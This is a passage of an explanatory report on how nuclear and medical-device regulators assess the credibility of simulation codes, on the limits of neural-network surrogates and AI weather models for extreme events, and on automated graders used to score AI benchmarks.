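| Britain | One use of a method in one safety case | The operator checks weakly validated parts by another method, and ONR may hire a contractor for its own analysis | The operator documents them, and inspectors look for uses outside them |
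| IAEA | The agency sets requirements but approves no codes | The operator has the safety assessment checked before using or submitting it | Operators and national regulators set them |

### France's three ranges

A French order of 2012 requires safety cases to rely on tools "qualified for the fields in which they are used". Guide 28 explains how to meet this requirement for codes that predict how fuel and its cladding behave, except in accidents that melt the fuel. The order is law, but the guide only makes recommendations, as French industry points out in its companion method, AFCEN's *PTAN RCC-C Qualification OCS* (2019).

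Guide 28 limits the use of a code by comparing three ranges. Suppose experiments have shown that a code works at pressures from 20 to 160 bar, which is its validation range. The operator studies how the experiments differ from the reactor, for example in size, and may also show from further data that the code works down to 10 bar. The validity range is then 10 to 160 bar. The utilisation range covers the conditions in the accident being simulated. If the pressure falls from 155 bar to 3, this range extends below the validity range, and the operator needs more evidence or has to show that pessimistic assumptions cover the gap.

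Stating the tested range of each variable is more useful than stating that a code "is validated", because a reviewer can see where the evidence ends. But these ranges don't show which combinations were tested. For example, experiments with fast flow at high pressure and slow flow at low pressure can cover the full range of both variables without testing fast flow at low pressure.

ASN says the grid, physical models and options in the safety study should match those in the validation runs. If they differ, the operator should redo the validation or estimate the effect of the difference. ASN also suggests restricting users' access to some settings. It allows tuning if the operator explains it, but warns that tuning can improve results in one range and make them worse outside it, as happened with the fuel-rod code that counted the cooling surface twice.

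Qualification applies to one version of a code. After a change, the operator may either argue that results are unaffected or rerun selected test cases, but a new physical model may require new validation. Beyond ordinary reactors, ITER, the international fusion project in southern France, revised its procedure for qualifying safety codes in 2018 to take account of the guide (F4E, 2018).

### Why both regulators look mainly at validation

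ASN and IRSN do not generally examine the evidence for code verification, so the operator does not have to send it. ONR expects operators to arrange independent checks that a method matches its documentation, but its inspectors, too, concentrate on validation. ONR considers verification "typically more straightforward" than validation and internal to a method's development.

Regulators have few specialists, and a comparison with an experiment tests the equations and the program together. But it is a fairly weak test of the program alone. If the measurements are uncertain by 5%, a coding fault that changes the temperature by 2% can go unnoticed, and tuning can hide a larger one. A hand calculation from the manual would immediately expose a fault like Framatome's mistyped packing factor, but a comparison with an experiment might miss it. In both countries, catching such faults depends mostly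 on tests that the regulator rarely sees.

### What British inspectors look for

ONR applies its guidance to spreadsheets, scripts and hand calculations as well as large codes. An operator may compare its code with another when experiments are impracticable, or to supplement weak experimental evidence. The second code must have separate developers and differ enough in its physics or numerical method to make the comparison worthwhile. Comparison with a closely related code may still help with verification.

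ONR acknowledges that analysts can mislead themselves, and it warns inspectors about tuning and about operators who select the data that suit them. It favours blind tests but notes that organisations rarely perform them. It also warns that an analyst can repeat a realistic calculation until the result is favourable, as in the earlier example of choosing between two sets of 59 runs. Operators should report evidence against their methods as well as for them.

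ONR also sees a warning sign when an operator repeatedly makes its assumptions less pessimistic as a plant ages. Each change may be justified, but ONR thinks a series of them may mean the operator does not understand how the equipment is deteriorating. Inspectors may then examine the models more closely.

ONR expects operators to use a second method where validation is weak or the uncertainty is large, but not to repeat the whole analysis. It often hires contractors for independent analysis or review, particularly for new reactor designs, but tells inspectors not to commission such work merely because ONR has done so before.

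A general approval may encourage people to use a code in conditions that its reviewers never considered. Judging each use separately avoids this but takes more work. ONR saves some of that work by telling inspectors to concentrate on what is new since an earlier assessment. Earlier assessments therefore work somewhat like approvals in practice, although an operator cannot cite one as permission.

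### The IAEA's second check

The IAEA's Requirement 18 states that codes used in safety analysis "shall undergo verification and validation". Under Requirement 21, the operator must also have its safety assessment independently verified before using it or submitting it to the regulator (2009 edition, quoted in Kearney, 2015, *Experience in independent verification of safety analyses*).

"Verification" here means checking the whole assessment, which is broader than code verification. A reviewer could confirm that every input matches the plant and still rely on the same faulty code. The regulator does its own review later. *Safety Assessment for Facilities and Activities* (Luis Hernandez, 2024) describes how the applicant assesses safety, the regulator reviews the assessment, and technical support organisations can provide an independent review.

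### How the FDA grades a model by risk

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell medical devices. A company may send the FDA a simulation of a device in place of some physical tests. Some devices contain a model of the patient, for example one built from scans, and show the model's results to a doctor. A newer idea is to simulate a device in a large group of virtual patients.

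Companies often failed to explain why anyone should trust the models in their device submissions, so the FDA issued *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation in medical device submissions* (2023), which it still lists as final. The guidance is not legally binding and covers only models based on physical or biological principles, not models learned from data. It builds on V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME).

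In a 2024 FDA webinar of the same title, Pras Pathmanathan, a senior scientist at the agency, explained the three steps that determine how much evidence a company needs:

1. The company states the question of interest, which must be about the real device or patient rather than the model. "Is the device safe?" is too broad.
2. It states the context of use, meaning what the model calculates and how far the answer will depend on it, compared with laboratory, animal or clinical data.
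3. It assesses the model risk, which combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequence of a wrong decision.

A model that supplies the only evidence has high influence, and one that supplements animal tests may have low influence. Consequences range from inconvenience to death, and the company should consider both how likely and how severe the harm is. Pathmanathan stressed that the consequence depends only on what would happen if the company answered the question wrongly, regardless of whether it used a model or other evidence.

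V&V 40 implicitly assumes that a company will validate its model with controlled laboratory tests. These tests work well for questions such as how much a metal implant heats up in an MRI scanner, which would be very hard to measure in patients, but less well for models that predict how a patient's body will respond. The FDA therefore defined eight unranked categories of evidence, including comparisons with data from animals, individual patients and patient populations.

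### From a metal implant to the evidence for it

The FDA illustrated the steps with a metal implant that the body repeatedly squeezes. The question is whether the implant will resist fatigue fracture under the worst expected load. The context of use is estimating a safety factor from simulation and physical fatigue tests. This factor is the stress the metal can withstand for the required number of cycles divided by the highest stress it will experience. If the metal can withstand 400 megapascals and the code calculates a peak of 250, the factor is 1.6.

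The example does not assign a risk, but the company might rate the model risk as medium if it considered the consequence high, because a fracture could injure the patient, and the influence low to moderate, because physical tests also count as evidence. The FDA recommends at least some evidence of three kinds.

For **code verification**, the company could calculate the stress in a wide plate with a small round hole, pulled from both ends. In theory, the peak stress is three times the applied stress, so an answer of 2.5 times on a very fine grid would suggest a fault. The FDA asks companies for such evidence, while ASN does not generally ask operators to send it.

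The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls solution verification **calculation verification**. A coarse grid tends to smooth out a sharp peak in stress. If a finer grid raises the peak from 250 to 280 megapascals, the safety factor falls from 1.6 to 1.43.

In validation, the company compares the simulation with measurements on real implants. V&V 40 divides this work into factors, each with several levels of rigour. One factor is the number of implants tested, and its levels are one, several, and enough for a statistical conclusion. A company with a medium risk grade could use it to justify testing several implants.

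More samples do not help if the test measures the wrong quantity. Suppose the company measures the force needed to squeeze the implant. That force depends on the stiffness of the whole structure, but a crack starts at the point of highest stress. The code could predict the force well for ten implants and still get the highest stress wrong. The company must therefore also consider whether its tests cover the features of the model that matter.

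Before gathering the evidence, the company writes down why the planned evidence should be enough, and the FDA recommends asking its staff for comments on the plan. Afterwards, the company judges whether the results are enough and writes a report on the model's credibility. None of the framework's nine steps calls for FDA staff to repeat the simulation.

If the model misses one of its goals, the company may argue that the evidence is still adequate. This is reasonable when the missed goal does not matter, but it also lets a company lower its standard after seeing the results. Companies are not required to show the FDA their plan beforehand, but one that does has less freedom to lower its standard, because reviewers know the original goals.

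Brent Craven, another FDA scientist, conceded in the webinar that the justification is "somewhat subjective sometimes". V&V 40 does not produce a numerical credibility score. When a risk falls between two levels, the default is the stricter one, but a company may argue for any level.

RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists, reported that the industry group AdvaMed objected to the FDA's draft guidance because it went beyond the credibility of models and described how to weigh all the evidence for a decision. That description is fair, but the FDA could hardly avoid doing this, since judging a model's influence requires considering the other evidence. An FDA reviewer said that, for the highest-risk class of devices, a company could in theory rely on models alone but would find it quite challenging in practice.

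### Publishing how wrong a model is

Regulators can also publish a model's measured errors and let users judge whether it is accurate enough. In 2007 the NRC and EPRI did this for five fire models in the report NUREG-1824, and they added more experiments in a 2016 supplement. Engineers use such models to predict, for example, whether a burning cabinet would damage the cables above it. The five range from simple formulas in a spreadsheet to a code that solves the equations of gas flow.

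The NRC and EPRI compared fire models' predictions with measurements from fire experiments. For each predicted quantity, they reported a bias, which is the average ratio of prediction to measurement, and the scatter around it. They also reported the range of conditions the experiments covered, using ratios such as flame height to ceiling height so that users can compare rooms of different sizes. Outside those ranges, the measured errors no longer show how accurate a model is.

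An engineer can use these errors to estimate the chance of failure. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model predicts cables will warm by 220 °C, and the cables fail at a rise of 240 °C. If the model overpredicts the rise by 10% on average, the best estimate is 200 °C. With a scatter of 10%, the standard deviation is 20 °C, so failure is two standard deviations away and has a chance of about 2%. With a scatter of 20%, the chance is about 16%. In both cases the model predicts the same 220 °C rise, which looks safe on its own.

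Nuclear engineers use a similar approach to prevent accidental chain reactions in stored or transported fuel. Their codes calculate the multiplication factor, the average ratio of neutrons in one generation to neutrons in the generation before. At 1, a chain reaction just sustains itself. Experimenters can set up assemblies with a factor of exactly 1, and engineers can measure the code's bias as its average error on them. If the code gives an average of 0.995 for these assemblies, a container calculated at 0.997 may really be at 1.002. *Determination of Bias and Bias Uncertainty for Criticality Safety Computational Methods* (Clarity, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) explains how to determine the bias and its uncertainty for a particular application.

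Validation data are not always published. IRSN's *A qualification report for the CRISTAL package* (2024) announced the first release to the scientific community of validation data for CRISTAL, which French companies use for criticality safety calculations. The data show how far CRISTAL's results differ from experiments, so outsiders can check whether the evidence fits a new use. They cannot do this when a regulator blacks out the results, as the NRC did in its public evaluation of EPRI's fuel analysis.

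### Whether the grade can be trusted

ONR, ASN and the FDA all ask for more evidence when an error could do more harm. ONR tells inspectors to weigh the time, trouble and money that more evidence would take against the confidence it would add. This is sensible, because a specialist who spends a month on a minor spreadsheet has less time for a reactor code. The weakness is that someone has to decide how much evidence to require before anyone knows where the faults are.

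Another invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose a regulator has 1,000 codes to review. One in ten is faulty, and 250 of the 1,000 support decisions where an error could cause serious harm. A deep review takes ten days per code and finds 90% of faulty codes, while a light review takes one day and finds 20%.

Reviewing every code deeply would take 10,000 days and miss 2.5 of the 25 faulty codes that could cause serious harm. If the regulator grades the codes first and recognises only 200 of the 250 that could cause serious harm, the work falls to 2,800 days, but the reviews miss six faulty codes. Four of those six are among the 50 codes that were graded too low. Whether grading first is worthwhile depends on how the regulator uses the 7,200 days it saves.

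The example assumes that grading mistakes are unrelated to faults, but they may well be related. Among other things, ONR considers the margin between the calculated result and the safety limit. In the first example of a plausible but wrong answer, the fault created an apparent margin of 120 degrees. If reviewers relax because of that margin, they are less likely to find the fault. If 30% of the 50 misgraded codes were faulty instead of 10%, light reviews would miss 12 faulty codes instead of four.

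Familiar methods can also get too little scrutiny. ONR tells inspectors to consider a method's history and suggests that they concentrate on new uses and modifications. DOE sites had used SASSI's subtraction method for about ten years before the Los Alamos comparison, and PIPESTRESS used what the plant's owner called accepted practice. Inspectors following ONR's guidance would probably have given both low priority.

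The FDA's grade avoids part of this problem, because neither influence nor consequence depends on what the code calculates. But influence is easy to underestimate. Suppose a company makes an implant in 12 sizes, uses a model to find the one most likely to break, and tests only that size. If the model identifies the wrong size, the weakest one never gets tested. Yet the model's influence looks low, because the physical test seems to provide the main evidence.

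Regulators could reduce these risks by basing the first grade on the consequence of an error and lowering it for a large margin only when evidence from outside the code supports that margin. They could also review a random sample of low-graded codes in depth. In the invented example, reviewing 80 of the 800 would take 720 extra days and would probably include about five of the 50 misgraded codes. Most of the misgraded codes would remain undiscovered, but the regulator would have its first measurement of how often the grading is wrong.

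## Learned models that replace simulation codes

The FDA's guidance on simulated medical devices leaves out learned models, such as the neural networks that engineers train as replacements, or surrogates, for slow simulation codes. *Neural Operator-Based Surrogate Model for CFD* (2026) lists nuclear examples, from a steam generator to a whole reactor system. Most of these imitate a particular code, while AI weather models learn from a reconstruction of past weather.

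### Training a network on 11,000 accidents

MAAP simulates accidents that badly damage a reactor core. It is fast enough for a single study, but some risk studies follow tens of thousands of possible accidents. To speed this up, Jeong, Khanal and colleagues (2026) trained a surrogate on MAAP runs in *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling*. They had 11,000 runs of one kind of accident, in which safety equipment loses its cooling water, at one reactor design, the Korean OPR1000. Each run simulates 72 hours of plant behavior.

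The surrogate takes a short series of ten readings that operators can see in the control room, such as pressures, temperatures and water levels, along with ten on/off signals for safety equipment and operators' actions. It predicts the ten readings five minutes later. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average squared difference between its predictions and MAAP's values. To simulate a whole 72-hour accident, the program feeds each prediction back in as input, 864 times in all.

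Jeong and colleagues tested the surrogate on 1,100 runs kept out of training and scored each simulated accident with R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a flat line at the average value. The median was 0.947, but 42 of the accidents (about 3.8%) scored below zero, which the median alone would not show.

Even these scores may overstate the surrogate's accuracy. The on/off signals it receives come from MAAP's log of each run, including the times when pumps started automatically because MAAP had calculated that the plant needed them. The surrogate is therefore given part of MAAP's answer. Someone who uses it in place of MAAP has no such log and must find those times another way.

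### Why a plausible answer is even weaker evidence

A fault in a conventional code sometimes produces an absurd result, which a plausibility check will catch. Training a network tends to remove this warning sign, because it adjusts the network until its output resembles past output. In the earlier example, 80% of the faulty codes produced output that looked right, and passing the check lowered the chance of a fault from 30% to 26%. If training raised that share to 98%, passing would lower the chance only to 29.8%.

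A surrogate can also match its documentation and still be wrong where accuracy matters most. The documentation describes a network, a data set and a training goal, usually a small average error, but not which equations the trained network solves. Suppose that five of the 1,000 accidents in the training data come close to a safety limit. An error of 50 degrees in each of those five adds 12.5 to the mean squared error, while an error of 10 degrees in each of the other 995 adds 99.5. Training can therefore reduce the average much more by improving the ordinary accidents.

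Researchers who want video generators to simulate the real world have a similar problem. The survey *Exploring the Evolution of Physics Cognition in Video Generation* (2025) found that common measures of video quality compare pixels or visual appearance and don't measure whether objects obey gravity. Newer benchmarks score physics separately. *PhyWorldBench* (2025) tested 12,600 videos generated by 12 models and found that the models struggled to produce realistic motion despite the videos' visual quality. For *CRONOS* (2026), researchers filmed real collisions, falls and objects passing behind one another, then had models generate 315 videos from these scenes. In the generated videos, some objects duplicated, stopped or moved backwards for no reason.

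*Physion-Eval* (2026) reports that ordinary viewers readily spotted physical glitches in videos, while leading AI models that can judge video largely missed them. But viewers know from experience how objects fall, and few have seen a reactor core overheat, so they are less able to judge a simulation of one. Small errors are hard to see even in familiar scenes. A ball dropped from two metres lands after 0.64 seconds, and if gravity were 20% too weak it would land after 0.71, about two video frames later. *PVBench* (2026) is designed to measure objects directly, using 600 prompts and 46 measures that include conservation laws. Its developers checked the automatic scores against human judgements, which is a reasonable test for gross faults but not for a delay of two frames.

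### Which parts of verification still apply

Many ordinary software checks also apply to surrogates. A wrong unit in the training data does as much harm as a wrong unit in a code's input, and a reviewer can look for it in the same way. The reviewer also has to check that the test data did not influence training. Jeong and colleagues scaled each reading by its lowest and highest values in all 11,000 runs, including the test runs. This probably made little difference, but a stricter procedure would have used only the training runs.

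Testers can verify the training software by having it fit a known formula, or by comparing the derivatives it uses to adjust the network's weights with finite-difference estimates. Passing these tests shows that the software carries out the training procedure correctly, but the trained network may still predict reactor behavior inaccurately.

A learned model is harder to reproduce than a conventional code because training usually starts from random weights. Jeong and colleagues trained their network four times with different random starting points, and the share of failed accidents varied with a standard deviation of one percentage point, or 11 accidents in 1,100. Roache's rule that verification covers one fixed version therefore has to apply to one set of trained weights, since retraining produces a new version even with the same data and program.

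An order-of-accuracy test does not work for a surrogate, because no theory predicts how fast the surrogate's error should shrink as the time step gets shorter. In a sound conventional code, shorter time steps reduce the error per step faster than they increase the number of steps, so the total error falls. Nothing guarantees this for a network. If every step adds 0.02 degrees of error whatever its length, 72 hourly steps add 1.4 degrees and 864 five-minute steps add 17. Jeong and colleagues found that errors built up as the simulated accident went on.

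### Fast solvers and weak opponents

Speed is the main reason to use a surrogate, and many claims about it are exaggerated. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, looked for every article that used machine learning to solve equations related to fluid flow and compared the learned solver's speed with that of a standard method. Of the 82 articles they found, 76 claimed that the learned solver outperformed the standard method, but 60 of those 76 (79%) used a weak baseline for the comparison.

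One common mistake was to compare a rough learned solver with a very accurate conventional one. Conventional solvers can also be run faster at lower accuracy. In a two-dimensional flow calculation, making the grid eight times coarser leaves 1/64 as many cells and often allows time steps eight times as long, so the solver does about 1/512 of the work. A learned solver that is 500 times faster than the fine-grid calculation, but only as accurate as the coarse one, is therefore no improvement on the coarse-grid calculation. The other common mistake was to compare the learned solver with an inefficient conventional method when a much faster one existed.

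McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons using stronger conventional methods, which outperformed the learned solvers in seven. They concentrated on highly cited articles about fairly simple problems, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field. They also suspect that researchers leave many failures unpublished, since only four of the 82 articles reported that the learned solver did worse.

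The choice of baseline still matters in newer work. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two AI weather models with an ensemble from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), a set of physics-based runs with slightly different starting conditions. When forecasting the probability of record heat three days ahead, the AI models had errors 24% and 21% smaller than the raw ensemble's. But weather services usually correct an ensemble statistically before they use it, and a simple correction reduced its error by 14%. Many of the earlier claims did not hold against a stronger baseline, but here the AI models' errors are still about 12% and 8% smaller than the corrected ensemble's.

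### Forecasting weather without precedent

Record-breaking weather is a good test of a learned model, because the training data contain nothing as extreme for that place and time of year. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model. It counts a record wherever weather in 2018 or 2020 was more extreme than anything from 1979 to 2017 at the same grid point in the same calendar month. There were 162,751 heat records in 2020 alone, although one heatwave can account for many of them.

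Most of the AI models had smaller temperature errors than HRES across all weather, but HRES did better on record-breaking weather at almost every forecast length. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record, which Zhang and colleagues compare to a soft cap on the predictions. The AI models also tended to make errors on the same events, so agreement between two of them would be weak evidence that a forecast was right.

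A surrogate with a soft cap would be dangerous in accident analysis, because it would underestimate the worst accidents and return a temperature that looks normal. But part of the cap comes from the training goal. Suppose a place has a record of 40 °C, a 20% chance of reaching 41 °C and an 80% chance of reaching 35 °C. The single forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average, 36.2 °C, so a model trained on squared error will not forecast a record even if it has estimated the chances perfectly. Each physics-based run gives one possible outcome, so some runs reach 41 °C.

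The scoring method can also favour either side. Zhang and three other researchers returned to the question in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The paper gives these numbers for every 100 heat records that occurred in 2022, using forecasts from one to ten days ahead.

| Model | Records forecast | Records missed | False alarms |
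|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES does better on a score calculated only from days when a record occurred, because that score ignores false alarms. On a score that penalises false alarms about three times as heavily as misses, the AI models generally do better at longer forecast lengths. Which model is better depends on the user. HRES catches 26 more records than Aurora but raises 88 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if missing a record does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm, which may well be true for heat warnings. The 2020 study also used tests that count false alarms, and HRES still did better, so the scoring method does not explain the whole result.

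Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem of the average by testing WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, AI models that produce many possible outcomes. In 2022, 39 to 45% of heat records were hotter than every run in the ECMWF ensemble, compared with 9 to 21% for the AI models. The AI models were also better calibrated, meaning that records occurred about as often as the models forecast. Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out that AI models have trouble with conditions beyond their training data, but any such trouble does not currently make their forecasts of record heat worse than the physics-based ones.

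However, they took the "true" weather from ECMWF's own starting conditions, which the AI models had also trained on. The other common reference is ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. The two references contained 795,818 and 622,799 records for 2022, and agreed on only 317,268. Measured against ERA5, the AI models lost most of their advantage and sometimes did worse. At 5,778 weather stations they again did better, but about half of the records were hotter than all their forecasts, compared with 62 to 63% for the ECMWF ensemble. Part of the gap between forecasts and station readings arises because a thermometer measures one spot and a forecast covers a grid cell.

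A model that forecasts heat better does not necessarily forecast wind better. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) studied 178 tropical cyclones. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted location better than the ECMWF ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare in 2025, but it underestimated the strongest winds. ERA5, which supplied much of its training data, also underestimates cyclone winds. Further training on ECMWF's operational data did not remove the error. A surrogate trained on a faulty reactor code could inherit the code's faults in the same way, and tests that used that code as the reference would not reveal them.

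### A declared range and a check for inputs outside it

Since nobody can verify a surrogate's equations, developers have proposed other safeguards. The simplest is to state the range of conditions in the training data and reject any input outside it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* (2025) describes a surrogate as interpolating between a limited number of full-code runs, so its answers are uncertain where those runs are sparse.

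Checking that each variable lies within its training range does not show that the training data cover the combination of values. *Deployment of Traditional and Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction* (2025) put learned models into CTF, a reactor cooling code, to predict the critical heat flux, the heat flow at which boiling water abruptly becomes much worse at cooling the fuel. In a set of 2,458 test points, every variable appeared to lie between its lowest and highest training values. But 66 of the points lay outside the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the training data. These points combined ordinary values in ways the training data did not cover. The French ranges for conventional codes have the same weakness. Checking against the convex hull also has limits, because the hull can contain large regions with no training data.

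Jeong and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a combination of values is. Suppose pressure and temperature have a correlation of 0.9 in the training data. If both are two standard deviations above average, the distance is 2.1. If one is two standard deviations above average and the other is two below, the distance is 8.9, although each value is just as unusual on its own as before.

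They calculate the distance using the surrogate's own predictions for the accident, before comparing them with MAAP. If the surrogate wrongly predicts that an extreme accident will be ordinary, the distance can be small, so this is partly a plausibility check. Even so, in randomly chosen pairs of one accident where the surrogate failed and one where it succeeded, the failure had the greater distance about 90% of the time.

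No such check can detect a change that the surrogate's inputs do not represent. For example, if a surrogate has no input for pipe insulation, Callaway's change to bare pipes would not alter its answer or the distance between its inputs and its training data.

### Putting the answer back into the equations

A residual check substitutes the surrogate's answer into the governing equations and measures what is left over. For the heated bar with the equation −u″ = f, the residual is −u″ − f. If the temperatures at both ends are right, the error anywhere in the bar is at most one-eighth of the largest residual, so a small residual everywhere is strong evidence that the answer is accurate. The tester also has to check the end temperatures, because adding 100 degrees to the correct solution everywhere leaves u″ unchanged and the residual would still be zero.

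In other problems, a small residual does not guarantee a small error. If a quantity grows at a rate equal to its own size, du/dt = u, a constant residual of 0.001 causes an error of 22 after ten units of time, because the error grows along with the solution. If the quantity decays at the same rate instead, the error never exceeds 0.001. Accidents can involve both growth and decay.

A residual check also requires every quantity in the equations. Jeong and colleagues' surrogate predicts pressures, temperatures and water levels but no flow rates, so its output alone cannot be used to check the plant's water balance. Like a test with a manufactured solution, a residual check cannot detect that the documents prescribe a wrong method.

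Some developers train neural networks to minimize the residual, and call them physics-informed neural networks. McGreivy and Hakim excluded these from their count because standard methods were already known to be much faster at solving ordinary forward problems. They also report that these networks often fail to reach a reasonable answer, even on simple problems. Because the networks are trained to make the residual small, a small residual at the training points is not independent evidence, and a tester should measure it at other points.

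### Holding back rare conditions

A developer can remove a whole class of extreme events from the training data, retrain the model and test it on those events. Wessel and colleagues recommend such experiments to find out how far a forecast depends on similar past events. A random test set cannot show this dependence because it is drawn from the same kinds of events as the training data. Jeong and colleagues' 1,100 test accidents, for example, all involved the same accident type and reactor design as the training accidents.

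Removing one region's rare events from the training data may leave similar events from other regions. GraphCast predicted the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024 well, and Zhang and colleagues mention that this may be because storms in other regions behaved similarly. If so, learning from those storms is useful for forecasting, but the test was easier than it looked. Developers will also usually want to retrain the model with the rare events included before releasing it, and the released weights will then differ from the ones they tested.

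Test data from a separate source can still come from conditions that the training data covers well. A blind test of the learned critical heat flux models used British experiments published in 1967, which were not in the training database. All of those points lay inside the convex hull of the training data, in a region with plenty of training points. The test could show whether the models had merely memorised their database, but not how they would behave in unfamiliar conditions. *Aggregation of Published Non-Uniform Axial Power Data* (Iskhakov, 2025) describes an OECD Nuclear Energy Agency benchmark that gives all teams the same data and blind tests, because many earlier studies had used small or private data sets.

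### Falling back on the original code

Jeong and colleagues used their distance check to decide when to fall back on MAAP. The surrogate handles the accidents most similar to its training data, and MAAP simulates the rest. With their threshold, the surrogate handled 36.8% of 550 accidents, or about 202, and none of these scored below zero in any of the four trainings. Without the check, about eight of 202 would have failed.

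With zero failures in 202, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. The pass mark was also low, since an accident with an R² of 0.5 would count as a success even though the surrogate could have missed a temperature peak entirely.

The fallback also removes much of the speed gain. MAAP still has to simulate 63% of the accidents, so the whole study would be only about 1.6 times faster even if the surrogate took no time. The surrogate saves an average of 0.368 MAAP runs per new accident, so it must handle nearly 30,000 accidents to save the 11,000 runs that were used to train and test it. A large risk study might reach that number. An operator who needs advice during an accident cannot wait for MAAP, and would have no answer whenever the check rejected the surrogate's.

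If the distance check accepts a wrong answer, the fallback to MAAP never runs. Running MAAP on a random sample of the accepted accidents would at least show how often this happens.

### What regulators have published

In September 2024 the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines* reports that it covers how to manage an AI system according to how much the system does without human control and the consequences of a failure. Slides from a briefing at WINS (2024), an institute for nuclear security, also list the use of existing safety engineering principles. But CNSC, ONR and NRC (2024) state that the paper represents neither requirements nor guidance, so an operator cannot meet a standard by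 following it. Any later rules would come from each agency separately.

The same month, the NRC held a workshop on how its existing rules apply to AI. The NRC's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence* lists preparing for safety reviews of future applications among the workshop's purposes. The existing rules probably suit some surrogates better than others. A learned formula for critical heat flux replaces one fitted formula inside a code, and reviewers already know how to compare such formulas with experiments. But a surrogate that replaces the whole code has no theory manual that reviewers could use to check its equations.

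The FDA has gone further for medicines. In January 2025 it issued draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, for companies that use AI to support a decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. *FDA Issues Detailed Guidance for Biopharma Industry*, a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, describes seven steps, applied in proportion to the model's risk, for showing that a model's output is credible for a particular context of use. The FDA applies the same ideas to simulated devices. However, the draft covers drugs and biological products, and the device guidance excludes learned models, so neither applies to a network that replaces the stress calculation for a metal implant.

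### Whether measured performance is enough

Some surrogates may not need verification of this kind. Weather forecasters can compare every forecast with what happened, so they can choose the model with the better record without knowing how it works. Conventional codes also contain formulas that engineers trust because they fit experiments, though nobody derived them from first principles. If a learned model makes smaller errors over thousands of forecasts, rejecting it because it has no stated equations could lead to more deaths in a heatwave.

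This argument works well for weather, where new measurements keep arriving. But accurate predictions of one quantity do not show that a model predicts the others accurately. Sebastian Engelke, who took part in the study of weather records in 2018 and 2020, said in a KIT press release (2026) that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events. Later results for probabilistic models weaken that claim for heat, while the results for cyclone winds support it. Physics World reports that his team is now testing probabilistic models too.

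Reactor accidents provide almost no measurements for testing a surrogate. Engineers can measure how well a surrogate agrees with the code that trained it, but this agreement doesn't show that either is accurate. For example, some fuel codes ignored the loss of thermal conductivity as fuel is used. A surrogate trained on one of these codes could have agreed with it perfectly and had the same error.

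Agreement with the code is still worth measuring, and a surrogate has an advantage here because engineers can run the original code on as many new accidents as their computing budget allows. If they draw 3,000 accidents at random and the surrogate fails on none, they can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000 accidents drawn the same way. But if only one accident in 100 comes near the safety limit, only about 30 of the tests would cover such accidents, and the failure rate among them could still be almost 10%. Engineers can draw more tests from near the limit, but they have to use the original code to find those accidents, because a surrogate that underestimates the worst cases would leave them out.

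## Automated graders that score AI systems

Engineers can test a surrogate by running the original code on the same accident. Developers of AI systems also need a reference when they run a benchmark, which is a set of tasks such as repairing software or solving mathematics problems. There may be thousands of answers, so a program usually marks them. The score depends on this automated grader, which can pass a wrong answer (a false acceptance) or fail a right one (a false rejection).

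### Tests, stored answers and judges

A test suite grades an AI system's code by running it. SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, takes its tasks from repairs that programmers made to 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the scoring. The AI system sees a report of the fault and the code as it was before the repair, but not the tests. The grader applies the system's change, then runs tests that failed on the old code and should now pass, along with tests that already passed and should still do so. Passing both sets is supposed to mean that the fault is fixed and the rest of the program still works.

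An answer-matching script compares a final answer with a stored one. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, is graded this way. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), a model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, often a whole number or an algebraic expression. A match shows that the model reached the stored answer, but not that its reasoning was sound. Scripts that mark ordinary text can be much cruder. For example, a script that searches for "refundable" also matches "the ticket is not refundable".

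A language-model judge is a second AI model that grades the first model's answer, which is useful when a right answer can take many forms. Omni-Judge, for example, receives a mathematics problem, a reference answer and a model's full solution. It extracts the final answer from the solution and checks whether that answer is equivalent to the reference. If the reference is wrong, even a judge that follows its instructions perfectly will give the wrong verdict.

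### Why the expected ranking does not show that a grader works

Checking that a benchmark ranks newer, larger models above older, smaller ones is only a plausibility check, and a very bad grader can pass it. Suppose three models answer 20%, 40% and 60% of the tasks correctly, and the grader passes every correct answer and half of the wrong ones. Their scores are then 60%, 70% and 80%. The models are still in the expected order, but the weakest one's score is three times its true accuracy. A grader that measured something else, such as how well a model follows formatting instructions, could also produce this order, because newer models tend to be better at many things.

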